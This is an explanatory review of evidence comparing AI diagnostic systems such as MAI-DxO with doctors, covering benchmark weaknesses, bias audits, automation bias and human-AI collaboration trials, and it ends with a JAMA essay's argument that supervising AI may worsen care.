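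MAI-DxO makes one language model play five roles. One role keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth limits costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The underlying model, used alone, investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right, at less than a quarter of the cost.

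The 2025 comparison was unfair to the doctors in several ways. The researchers told them not to use search engines or other outside sources, partly because they could have found the published answers online. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Even the most accurate of them was right in only 41% of cases.

Microsoft's second study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), allows an estimate of how much one of these handicaps, the lack of reference materials, mattered. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. Access to references therefore narrowed the gap with the AI from about 61 points to about 47. Punto Informatico's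 *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that no specialists took part. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. Comparison with a generalist is right for a patient in a remote clinic with one generalist, but not for a patient whose generalist would call in three specialists.

Nori and colleagues also couldn't measure false alarms in their 2025 test, because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The test used published puzzles, in which rare diseases are much more common than in a waiting room. A system that readily suspects a pheochromocytoma will do well on these puzzles, but it could alarm many ordinary patients with headaches and racing hearts.

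This objection applies less to the 325 emergency patients in the 2026 study, whose diseases were more typical. The AI's lead fell from 47 points to about 34, mainly because the doctors did better. But Libnanews' *Medizinische Diagnose* reports that the hospital had admitted all of these patients and that each had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The study therefore left out the people whom an emergency department examines and sends home, who would be harmed most by a needless diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency patients also came from the same Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC-IV records, so the evidence from real emergency patients is less varied than one would expect from three separate studies.

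Most of the AI's success comes from the underlying language model, not from Microsoft's five roles. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the puzzles. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case, but it made almost no difference for the emergency patients.

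### Who decides what the patient had

In the 2025 puzzles, the correct answer was the published diagnosis, and the language model o3 graded whether each answer was close enough that treatment would be largely the same. MAI-DxO was also running on o3, so the grading might have been biased towards MAI-DxO's answers. But when doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3's grades on only five, and thought four of those were too strict, so biased grading can't explain a gap of 60 points.

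The reference diagnoses for the emergency patients are less reliable. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the same share of the unchecked diagnoses is wrong, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would score only 82% on those cases, and about 86% on all 325 if the 71 are among them. An AI could then score 80% overall either by being right more than 90% of the time or by being right less often but repeating some of the mistakes in the records, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The true share of errors may be lower, for instance if the reviewers chose doubtful cases. Random errors in the reference diagnoses would make the gap between doctors and AI look smaller than it is, because they would lower the more accurate side's score more. But the AI's lead would look larger than it is if the AI tends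 to make the same errors as the hospital's doctors did.

A script concordance test scores answers by how many experts chose them. Each question describes a patient, adds a new finding and asks whether a particular diagnosis has become more or less likely. If six of ten experts answer "more likely", three "unchanged" and one "less likely", the usual scoring gives those answers a full mark, half a mark and a sixth of a mark respectively. McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to language models in 2025 and found that the models matched medical students but not senior doctors.

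This is a real warning, because revising a diagnosis when new evidence arrives is central to a doctor's work, and a system can do very well on multiple-choice exams without being good at it. But the test measures agreement with experts, so an AI that was right when most of the panel was wrong would lose marks. The test can therefore show that an AI is worse than the experts, but not that it is better. A fairer test would follow the patients and reward changes in estimates toward the disease that was eventually found.

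### Weaknesses that a final diagnosis can hide

Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on successive stages of a case. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that all of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did consistently poorly at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. Brodeur and colleagues found that the AI's lead over doctors was largest when patients had just arrived and the least information was available. The two results are compatible, because an AI can do badly at this early stage and still outperform doctors who find it just as hard. On arrival, o1 missed the diagnosis for a third of the emergency patients but still did better than both doctors.

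Bad advice can also follow a correct diagnosis. The NOHARM benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The worst of 31 language models made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A model's scores on other medical benchmarks predicted its safety only moderately well.

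The 22% figure is for the worst model. The best models did better on safety than the generalist doctors in the same study, so the figure isn't a reason to prefer doctors. But the benchmark does show that a hospital can't assume a system's advice is safe just because its diagnoses are accurate.

### Results from older models

Medical studies take so long to publish that most of these systems were out of date when the results appeared. Tu and colleagues' version of AMIE used PaLM 2, and Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had already replaced o1-preview. On the same 70 published puzzles, GPT-4 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 73% and o1-preview in 89%. The published comparisons therefore probably understate how well the best current systems diagnose from text.

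However, a newer model isn't always more accurate. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 72% of Microsoft's puzzles on its own, a smaller share than the older GPT-5 did. With MAI-DxO, it solved nearly 87%, more than GPT-5 did with the same help.

Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on old published cases, which would inflate their scores. The evidence so far suggests that this effect is small. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in o1-preview's performance between cases published before and after its training data ended. MAI-DxO's developers set aside the 56 most recent puzzles, and it did about as well on those as on the rest.

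### What "AI outperforms doctors" can mean

There is good evidence that a language model is more likely than a generalist to name a patient's disease, or include it in a short list, when each works alone from the same written information and the patient has an identifiable disease. The model's smallest lead was about 3 percentage points, over the better of two senior doctors when emergency patients were admitted. On published diagnostic puzzles, its lead was 47 points over generalists who could use reference materials and 60 or more over those who could not. In breast screening, the claim that AI diagnoses better means that it has higher sensitivity than a specialist reader.

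None of the comparisons in this section tested a language model against a team of specialists, or against a doctor who could examine the patient. They also provide little evidence about how often a model would diagnose a disease in healthy people. If a doctor disagrees with the AI after feeling a hard lump in the patient's belly, she is relying on evidence that these tests excluded, so the AI's better score is a weak reason for her to defer to it.

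## How AI and doctors compare on bias

An AI that diagnoses more patients correctly than doctors do may still make more mistakes about women, Black patients or people on low incomes. Researchers look for such bias in two main ways. In an altered-patient test, they describe the same case several times, changing only the patient's race, sex or income, and check whether the diagnosis or advice changes. They also use patients with known diagnoses to measure the error gap, the difference between two groups in how often a doctor or an AI misdiagnoses them.

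A system can pass an altered-patient test and still have a large error gap. Suppose women with a certain heart condition have textbook chest pain less often than men, and an AI ignores the patient's sex. It will give the same answer for a man and a woman with identical descriptions, but it will miss the condition more often in women because fewer of them have textbook chest pain.

Cognitive biases are a different problem because these faulty habits of thought can affect any patient. One is premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which opened with a distracting detail, such as past prostate cancer in a man with liver disease. Students scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 on cases without such a detail and 0.11 on cases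 that opened with one, which they also read faster. The researchers had told them to work quickly, which may have enlarged the effect. Premature closure is unfair to a group only if doctors do it more often with that group's patients.

### When a different diagnosis is justified

It isn't always a mistake for a doctor to change a diagnosis when only the patient's race or sex changes. In *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care*, Howren, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave 1,031 American primary care doctors the case of a patient with fever, joint pain, tiredness and sensitivity to sunlight. The patient had lupus, an autoimmune disease. Each doctor saw one of four versions, identical except for race and sex, and named the three diagnoses they thought most likely.

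Lupus is much more common in some groups than in others. To see how much this matters, suppose every new lupus patient has these symptoms, and another 30 people per 100,000 in each group develop them each year from other causes. The third column shows the resulting chance that a patient with the symptoms has lupus.

| Patient | New lupus cases per 100,000 a year | Chance of lupus, given the symptoms | Doctors who listed lupus |
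|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 30.5 | 50% | 72.2% |
| White woman | 5.3 | 15% | 68.0% |
| Black man | 2.1 | 7% | 60.1% |
| White man | 0.6 | 2% | 55.3% |

Bayes' theorem therefore requires different estimates for patients with the same symptoms. But a doctor can estimate a low chance of lupus in a white man and still list it as a possible diagnosis, since a blood test is cheap and men tend to have more severe disease by the time they are diagnosed. Although the doctors also saw test results that pointed towards lupus, the share who diagnosed it was about 10 percentage points higher for the Black woman than for the white man. An altered-patient test is easiest to interpret when race or sex shouldn't affect the answer, such as how much pain relief to give for a broken leg.

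### Language models and altered patients

In the largest audit of this kind, published in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. All nine models showed these patterns.

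Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no evidence of either bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, with patients of four races and both sexes. Some cases stated the patient's race and sex, while in others only a name suggested them. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant. When they corrected within each configuration separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients.

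The audit measured pain ratings precisely enough to be informative. On the 50 cases that a clinician had written, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids, the strongest painkillers, were less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons on the same 50 cases, the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. On their own six cases, they could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. The researchers mostly tested smaller or cheaper models, not the strongest ones.

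Some of the disagreement between audits may come from randomness. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Young and Matthews call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. One of the models they tested gave a different pain rating in 35% of repeat runs. An audit that only counted changed answers could mistake this instability for bias. Young and Matthews cite one study in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to exam questions, and another in which models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on an unchanged prompt. The tasks were different, but the overlap shows why a count of changed answers needs a baseline.

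However, randomness does not explain Omar and colleagues' results well, because random changes would mostly cancel out over so many answers. A better explanation is that the audits asked about different decisions and different patients. Young and Matthews did not vary housing, income or sexuality. They also cite a study of emergency triage in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led models to give patients a harmfully wrong priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Results also differ between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

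### Doctors and altered patients

Hospital records suggest that staff treat patients differently by race, ethnicity and sex. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Triage staff tended to rate Black and Hispanic patients as less urgent than white patients, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively than white patients with the same main symptoms. This suggests that triage staff had underestimated how ill they were. Young and Matthews cite another emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar.

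Records can't fully separate bias from real differences between patients, and the experiments that can have produced mixed results. *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* found that a patient's sex, age, social status, migration background or sexual orientation had no consistent effect on how willing students were to help or how cooperative they expected the patient to be. But these ratings provide little evidence about bias in diagnosis. People may also show less bias when they know a researcher is watching.

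The models' biases can differ from these human patterns. In Omar and colleagues' study, the models sent Black patients to urgent care more often, whereas the triage staff in Joseph and colleagues' study gave Black patients less urgent ratings. A hospital therefore can't assume that an AI's mistakes will resemble its doctors'. A bias towards more care can also harm people, by leading to needless procedures.

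### Studies that tested both

Few studies have put doctors and AI through the same test for bias. In 2023, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* compared two chatbots' answers on 19 cases with clinicians' answers from older studies. Both groups' answers sometimes changed with the patient's race, sex or social status, but in different ways. One chatbot suggested heart disease for every group except Hispanic men. The researchers recorded only one chatbot answer per version of each case, so some of the chatbots' changes may have been random.

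In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) reused an experiment in which 222 medical students and junior doctors rated the pain of a Black patient and a white patient. The trainees also judged statements about biological differences between races, 11 of which were false. Deb and Rodman gave the same material to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race for the trainees or the models. The trainees accepted 12% of the false statements, GPT-4 9% and Gemini Pro 24%. Accepting more false statements was associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients in both trainees and models, but the estimate of this association is very imprecise.

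The closest comparison of error gaps is in radiology. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared an AI called CheXzero with three specialist radiologists on the same 666 chest X-rays. The AI was at least as accurate as the radiologists on the three findings the paper highlights, including fluid around the lungs. But the share of ill patients it called healthy differed more than the radiologists' did between men and women, Black and white patients, and old and young patients.

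This is evidence that an accurate AI can be less fair than doctors, but it probably overstates the difference. Yang and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' results. If one radiologist missed more disease in women and another missed more in men, averaging would have hidden both biases. Their p-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, also can't reflect the uncertainty in a sample of only 666 images.

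In a much larger set of X-rays, CheXzero wrongly cleared women aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than women over 80. It also tended to raise the fewest false alarms in the groups it wrongly cleared most often, so part of the gap may come from applying one threshold to everybody. A hospital could reduce the gap by lowering the threshold for younger women, though this would cause more false alarms among them.

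CheXzero is an older image model, and the other two studies compared early chatbots with trainees or with answers from past experiments. No study appears to have tested current language models and practising doctors on the same large set of real cases and compared their error gaps, so it is unknown whether the best current systems are more or less biased than the doctors they outperform.

### Whether AI advice makes doctors less biased

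Doctors who get equally good AI advice about all patients won't necessarily make equally good decisions about them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half the doctors saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

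With the advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap was almost unchanged. It would have disappeared if every doctor had adopted the correct advice, but many did not. The direction of the gap is surprising, since an earlier study with the same videos had found the opposite bias. The trial used one case and had 25 doctors in each group, so it is weak evidence of how biased doctors are in general.

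Northwestern University's *New study suggests racial bias exists in photo based diagnosis* (2024) reports that AI assistance made doctors more accurate at diagnosing skin disease from photographs, but that their accuracy still differed by skin colour.

Doctors may also fail to correct a machine's bias. *Clinician Behavior When Skin-Tone Affects Test Results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2025) examines 3.5 million emergency visits by American veterans and a screening device that is biased by skin tone. Doctors followed up Black patients less often than white patients with the same reading, although allowing for the device's bias would have meant following them up more often. This seriously weakens the idea that a doctor's judgement protects minorities from biased AI, because these doctors had the patient in front of them and still made the disadvantage worse.

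### An AI that is better overall but worse for a minority

Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The AI correctly diagnoses 92% of the majority patients but only 72% of the minority patients, perhaps because its training data included few minority patients. Doctors correctly diagnose 80% of each group.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Majority right (of 900) | Minority right (of 100) | Total right |
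|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everyone | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| Doctors for everyone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| AI for the majority, doctors for the minority | 828 | 80 | 908 |

If the hospital had to choose between AI for everyone and doctors for everyone, it would face a hard question of justice. The AI would correctly diagnose 108 more majority patients than doctors would, but 8 fewer minority patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects to relying on total accuracy in such cases because doing so sacrifices the few for the many.

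The mixed rule avoids this choice. Compared with AI for everyone, it helps the minority without harming the majority, and it narrows the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 12. Someone who cares only about equality might prefer doctors for everyone, which would give both groups the same error rate, but would also lead to 108 more wrong diagnoses in the majority than the mixed rule and no more correct ones in the minority.

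The example also reverses the usual advice to defer to the AI because it is more accurate overall. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, a doctor who disagrees with this AI about a minority patient is right more than half the time, so she should follow her own judgement. This argument for human diagnosis depends entirely on accuracy, and it would fail once developers raised the AI's accuracy for the minority above 80%.

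But group-specific rules have drawbacks. Sorting patients by race is crude, and many people have mixed ancestry. Minority patients may also resent being sent to a separate and perhaps slower service, and developers may feel less pressure to improve an AI that hospitals no longer use for these patients. A hospital can avoid some of these problems if it sorts patients by what causes the AI's errors. If the AI fails on photographs of dark skin, the hospital can send every such photograph to a doctor, whatever the patient's race.

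The hospital also needs enough data. If the 72% and 80% came from separate samples of 100 patients each, the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval would be about −4 to 20 points. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 440 patients in each sample. A group-specific rule is acceptable if the difference is well established, patients know about the rule, and the hospital drops it when the AI improves. Refusing such a rule to treat everyone alike would leave 8 in every 100 minority patients with a wrong diagnosis the hospital could have avoided.

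### Hummel's demand for evidence

AI might also wrong patients by causing doctors to disbelieve them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, such as when prejudice leads a doctor to doubt a patient's account of her pain. Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that anyone who accuses health AI of epistemic injustice needs evidence both that the injustice occurs and that it makes the system's effects undesirable overall.

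Hummel points out that discounting what someone says is not always unjust. A doctor may do so because they trust a machine too much, which is a mistake but not an injustice if they have no prejudice against the patient. The patient may also lack the relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care about landing safely, but nobody wrongs them by not asking them how to fly the plane. Even an injustice has to be weighed against other considerations, such as better health.

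Hummel argues that NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, meets the test. Critics say that it lacks good evidence and gives marginalized patients inflated scores. A study of one component found that the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Doctors who trust the score may therefore disbelieve the people who most need pain relief. Hummel concludes that this is epistemic injustice, because an inaccurate score overrides what patients and doctors know.

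On this view, the charge of injustice depends heavily on accuracy. If a score predicted addiction much better than patients or doctors could, setting their predictions aside might not be unjust. But Hummel separates answering a medical question from deciding which question to ask. A tool that lowers the number of opioid prescriptions can turn fewer prescriptions into the goal, and the score's accuracy doesn't show whether that goal is right. Patients in pain have knowledge relevant to that question, however good the AI is.

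But a lack of evidence may reflect who gets studied. Only two of the five X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used recorded patients' race, so nobody could have found a racial gap in the other three, however large. Hummel accepts that demanding evidence can be unjust. People with fibromyalgia, for example, have lasting pain that standard tests do not detect, so a researcher who accepts only those tests as evidence repeats the dismissal these patients complain of.

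Hummel is right that missing evidence can't prove an injustice, but it also can't prove fairness. A critic who says a system has wronged patients should have to show it. By the same standard, a hospital that wants to use the system on a group of patients should have to show that it works for them.

### Whether giving reasons exposes bias

Asking for reasons exposes a bias when the reason given is a false belief about a group, like those in Deb and Rodman's study. More often, the reasons given for a biased judgement sound plausible. In Howren and colleagues' survey, 88% of the doctors who left lupus off their list named another rheumatic disease, which the patient's joint pain supported. No single answer looked biased, and researchers found the difference only by comparing the answers of hundreds of doctors who had seen different versions of the patient.

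Written reasons can also pass on bias. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine leading language models read medical notes with and without stigmatizing language. All of them tended to recommend less intensive treatment when the notes contained such language, much as clinicians had in earlier research. A doctor who records a dismissive impression of a patient may therefore influence both the people and the AIs that read the note later.

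Repeated testing is a better way to find bias, and it is much easier with an AI. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 answers and paid about $15 for the ones from commercial services. Howren and colleagues offered each doctor $30 to $50 and asked about only one version of the lupus patient, because a doctor would notice if the same case appeared again with the patient's race changed. Researchers can therefore estimate the average bias of a thousand doctors, but they can hardly estimate the bias of the one doctor treating a particular patient.

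An AI's bias may also be easier to correct than a doctor's. UCSF reports that changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, and *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, also found such methods promising. *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, a small pilot study, found that training had no effect on how clinicians rated treatment plans, but their ratings had not differed by the patient's race to begin with, so the study can't show whether training reduces bias.

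These advantages are useful only if somebody tests the AI. An undetected bias in a widely used model affects patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors' biases may partly cancel out. A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. In Young and Matthews' audit, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose for the same white male patients ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Hospitals would therefore need to repeat altered-patient tests after each update. They would also need to compare error rates between groups of their own patients, because invented cases can't reveal how a disease looks different in people who were rare in the AI's training data.

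## Whether doctors improve on the AI's diagnosis

The usual plan for AI in medicine is to give the doctor the AI's answer and let her make the final decision. Together they could outperform either one alone, since each can correct some of the other's errors. In most experiments, doctors with AI have done better than doctors without it, but no better than AI alone.

### Three trials with different results

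In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases unaided, then revised their lists using either search tools alone or search tools and a Google language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors answered open questions about how to care for five patients.

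| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Quality of written reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among the first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Points on experts' scoring schemes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

The trial in the first row is too small to prove that AI doesn't help doctors, though people often cite it as proof. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from −4 to 8. Doctors earned points for plausible alternatives, for findings for and against each one, and for sensible next steps, so the scores aren't shares of correct diagnoses. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, which is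 compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

The 92% is even less certain because it comes from three runs on six cases. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and five of the 25 doctors in the AI group had never used a language model.

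In the management trial, the doctors captured nearly all of the AI's advantage and matched its performance, while those in the other two trials captured only part of it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists several possible reasons, including the type of task and the scoring, and notes that doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. The type of task seems especially important. A management plan has many parts, so a doctor can add the AI's good ideas while keeping her own, but if she and the AI disagree about a diagnosis, she has to decide which of them is wrong.

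However, the doctors matched only GPT-4. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that o1-preview alone later scored about 42 points higher on five management cases than doctors using GPT-4. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring favored long answers, and the experiment did not test doctors using o1-preview.

### Trials in which the doctor answers first

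Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors had used the chatbot badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a customized GPT-4 on the same six cases, with the same scoring, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*. The customized version showed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticized both. One group of doctors answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and the other group saw it first.

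Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the teams' scores. So a better way of working together seems to have recovered most of what doctors lost with the plain chatbot. But these doctors had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. The 75% also comes from the first attempts of the group that answered first, so part of that group's gain may come from looking at the case twice. McDuff and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups a second look.

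In Everett and colleagues' trial, having doctors answer before they saw the AI's opinion brought no measurable benefit, although committing to an answer first should make a doctor harder to sway. The doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first. One likely cause is that the doctors pasted their answers into the system before it gave its own, and the AI partly repeated them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. This sometimes happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI finish its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's, which would also test the value of two independent judgements.

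In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer exam-style questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can work out from the published counts whether the doctor, the AI, both or neither was right in each of the 736 decisions.

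| Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 (82.6%) |

The AI alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors improved a great deal, but they would have got 36 more decisions right by adopting all of the AI's answers. If they had always known whether to believe their own answer or the AI's, they would have got 692 right, or 94%. So the doctors knew things the AI didn't, but they couldn't reliably tell when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

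The doctors corrected about half of their initial mistakes. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found lower correction rates, 35% to 47%, among junior specialists who made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

A doctor advised by an AI can show automation bias, which is following a machine's answer when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's answer although the machine is known to be more accurate. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up 17 of the 48 answers that only they had right and failed to adopt 61 of the 171 that only the AI had right. They therefore missed more correct answers by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much. Not all 61 are cases of algorithm aversion, though, since a doctor who doesn't know how accurate an AI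 is can reasonably prefer her own answer.

Automation bias can be severe, even among experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

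Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

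The trial shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, which is a weaker finding than its title claims. The comparison group received correct recommendations, so a doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely would probably have scored lower than that group by missing the good advice, even with no automation bias. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap was due to harm from the bad advice.

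Published rates of automation bias also depend on what researchers divide by. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected an error of their own in only 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a rate of 0.2%, or 12 of 5,264 readings. That rate is low mostly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings. When it was wrong, it misled pathologists about one time in ten.

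According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

A general warning to trust the AI less will lead doctors to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more correct ones, and a warning to trust it more will do the opposite. Doctors need a signal of how reliable the AI is in the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted into half of the cases. Some doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. However, inserted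 errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect, and a mistake that all the models tend to make would get a green light.

### How radiologists weighed an AI's prediction

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists for an experiment with chest X-rays. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but the AI's predictions did not. Yet the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones, as Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, explained in a talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

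The AI's predictions had no effect on average, but they helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure. The researchers traced the lack of an average benefit to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence.

Their first mistake was to give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by four, raising the chance to 80%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, she only doubles the odds and arrives at 67%. If the threshold for treatment is 70%, the patient would then go without treatment they need.

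The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This makes a radiologist too confident when she and the AI agree, because she counts the same evidence twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could make this one worse.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help.

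### Averages over many experiments

Medical Economics describes two reviews that reached similar results. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their results, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the teams did worse on average than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

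The second finding is weaker than the first, because a team that fails to beat the AI may still match it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis limited to language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that teams did not always outperform AI alone, but they consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### The argument that supervision will worsen care

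In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew a much stronger conclusion in JAMA. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes roughly the following argument:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.
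2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. Doctors who supervise AI in order to correct its errors will therefore probably make care worse.

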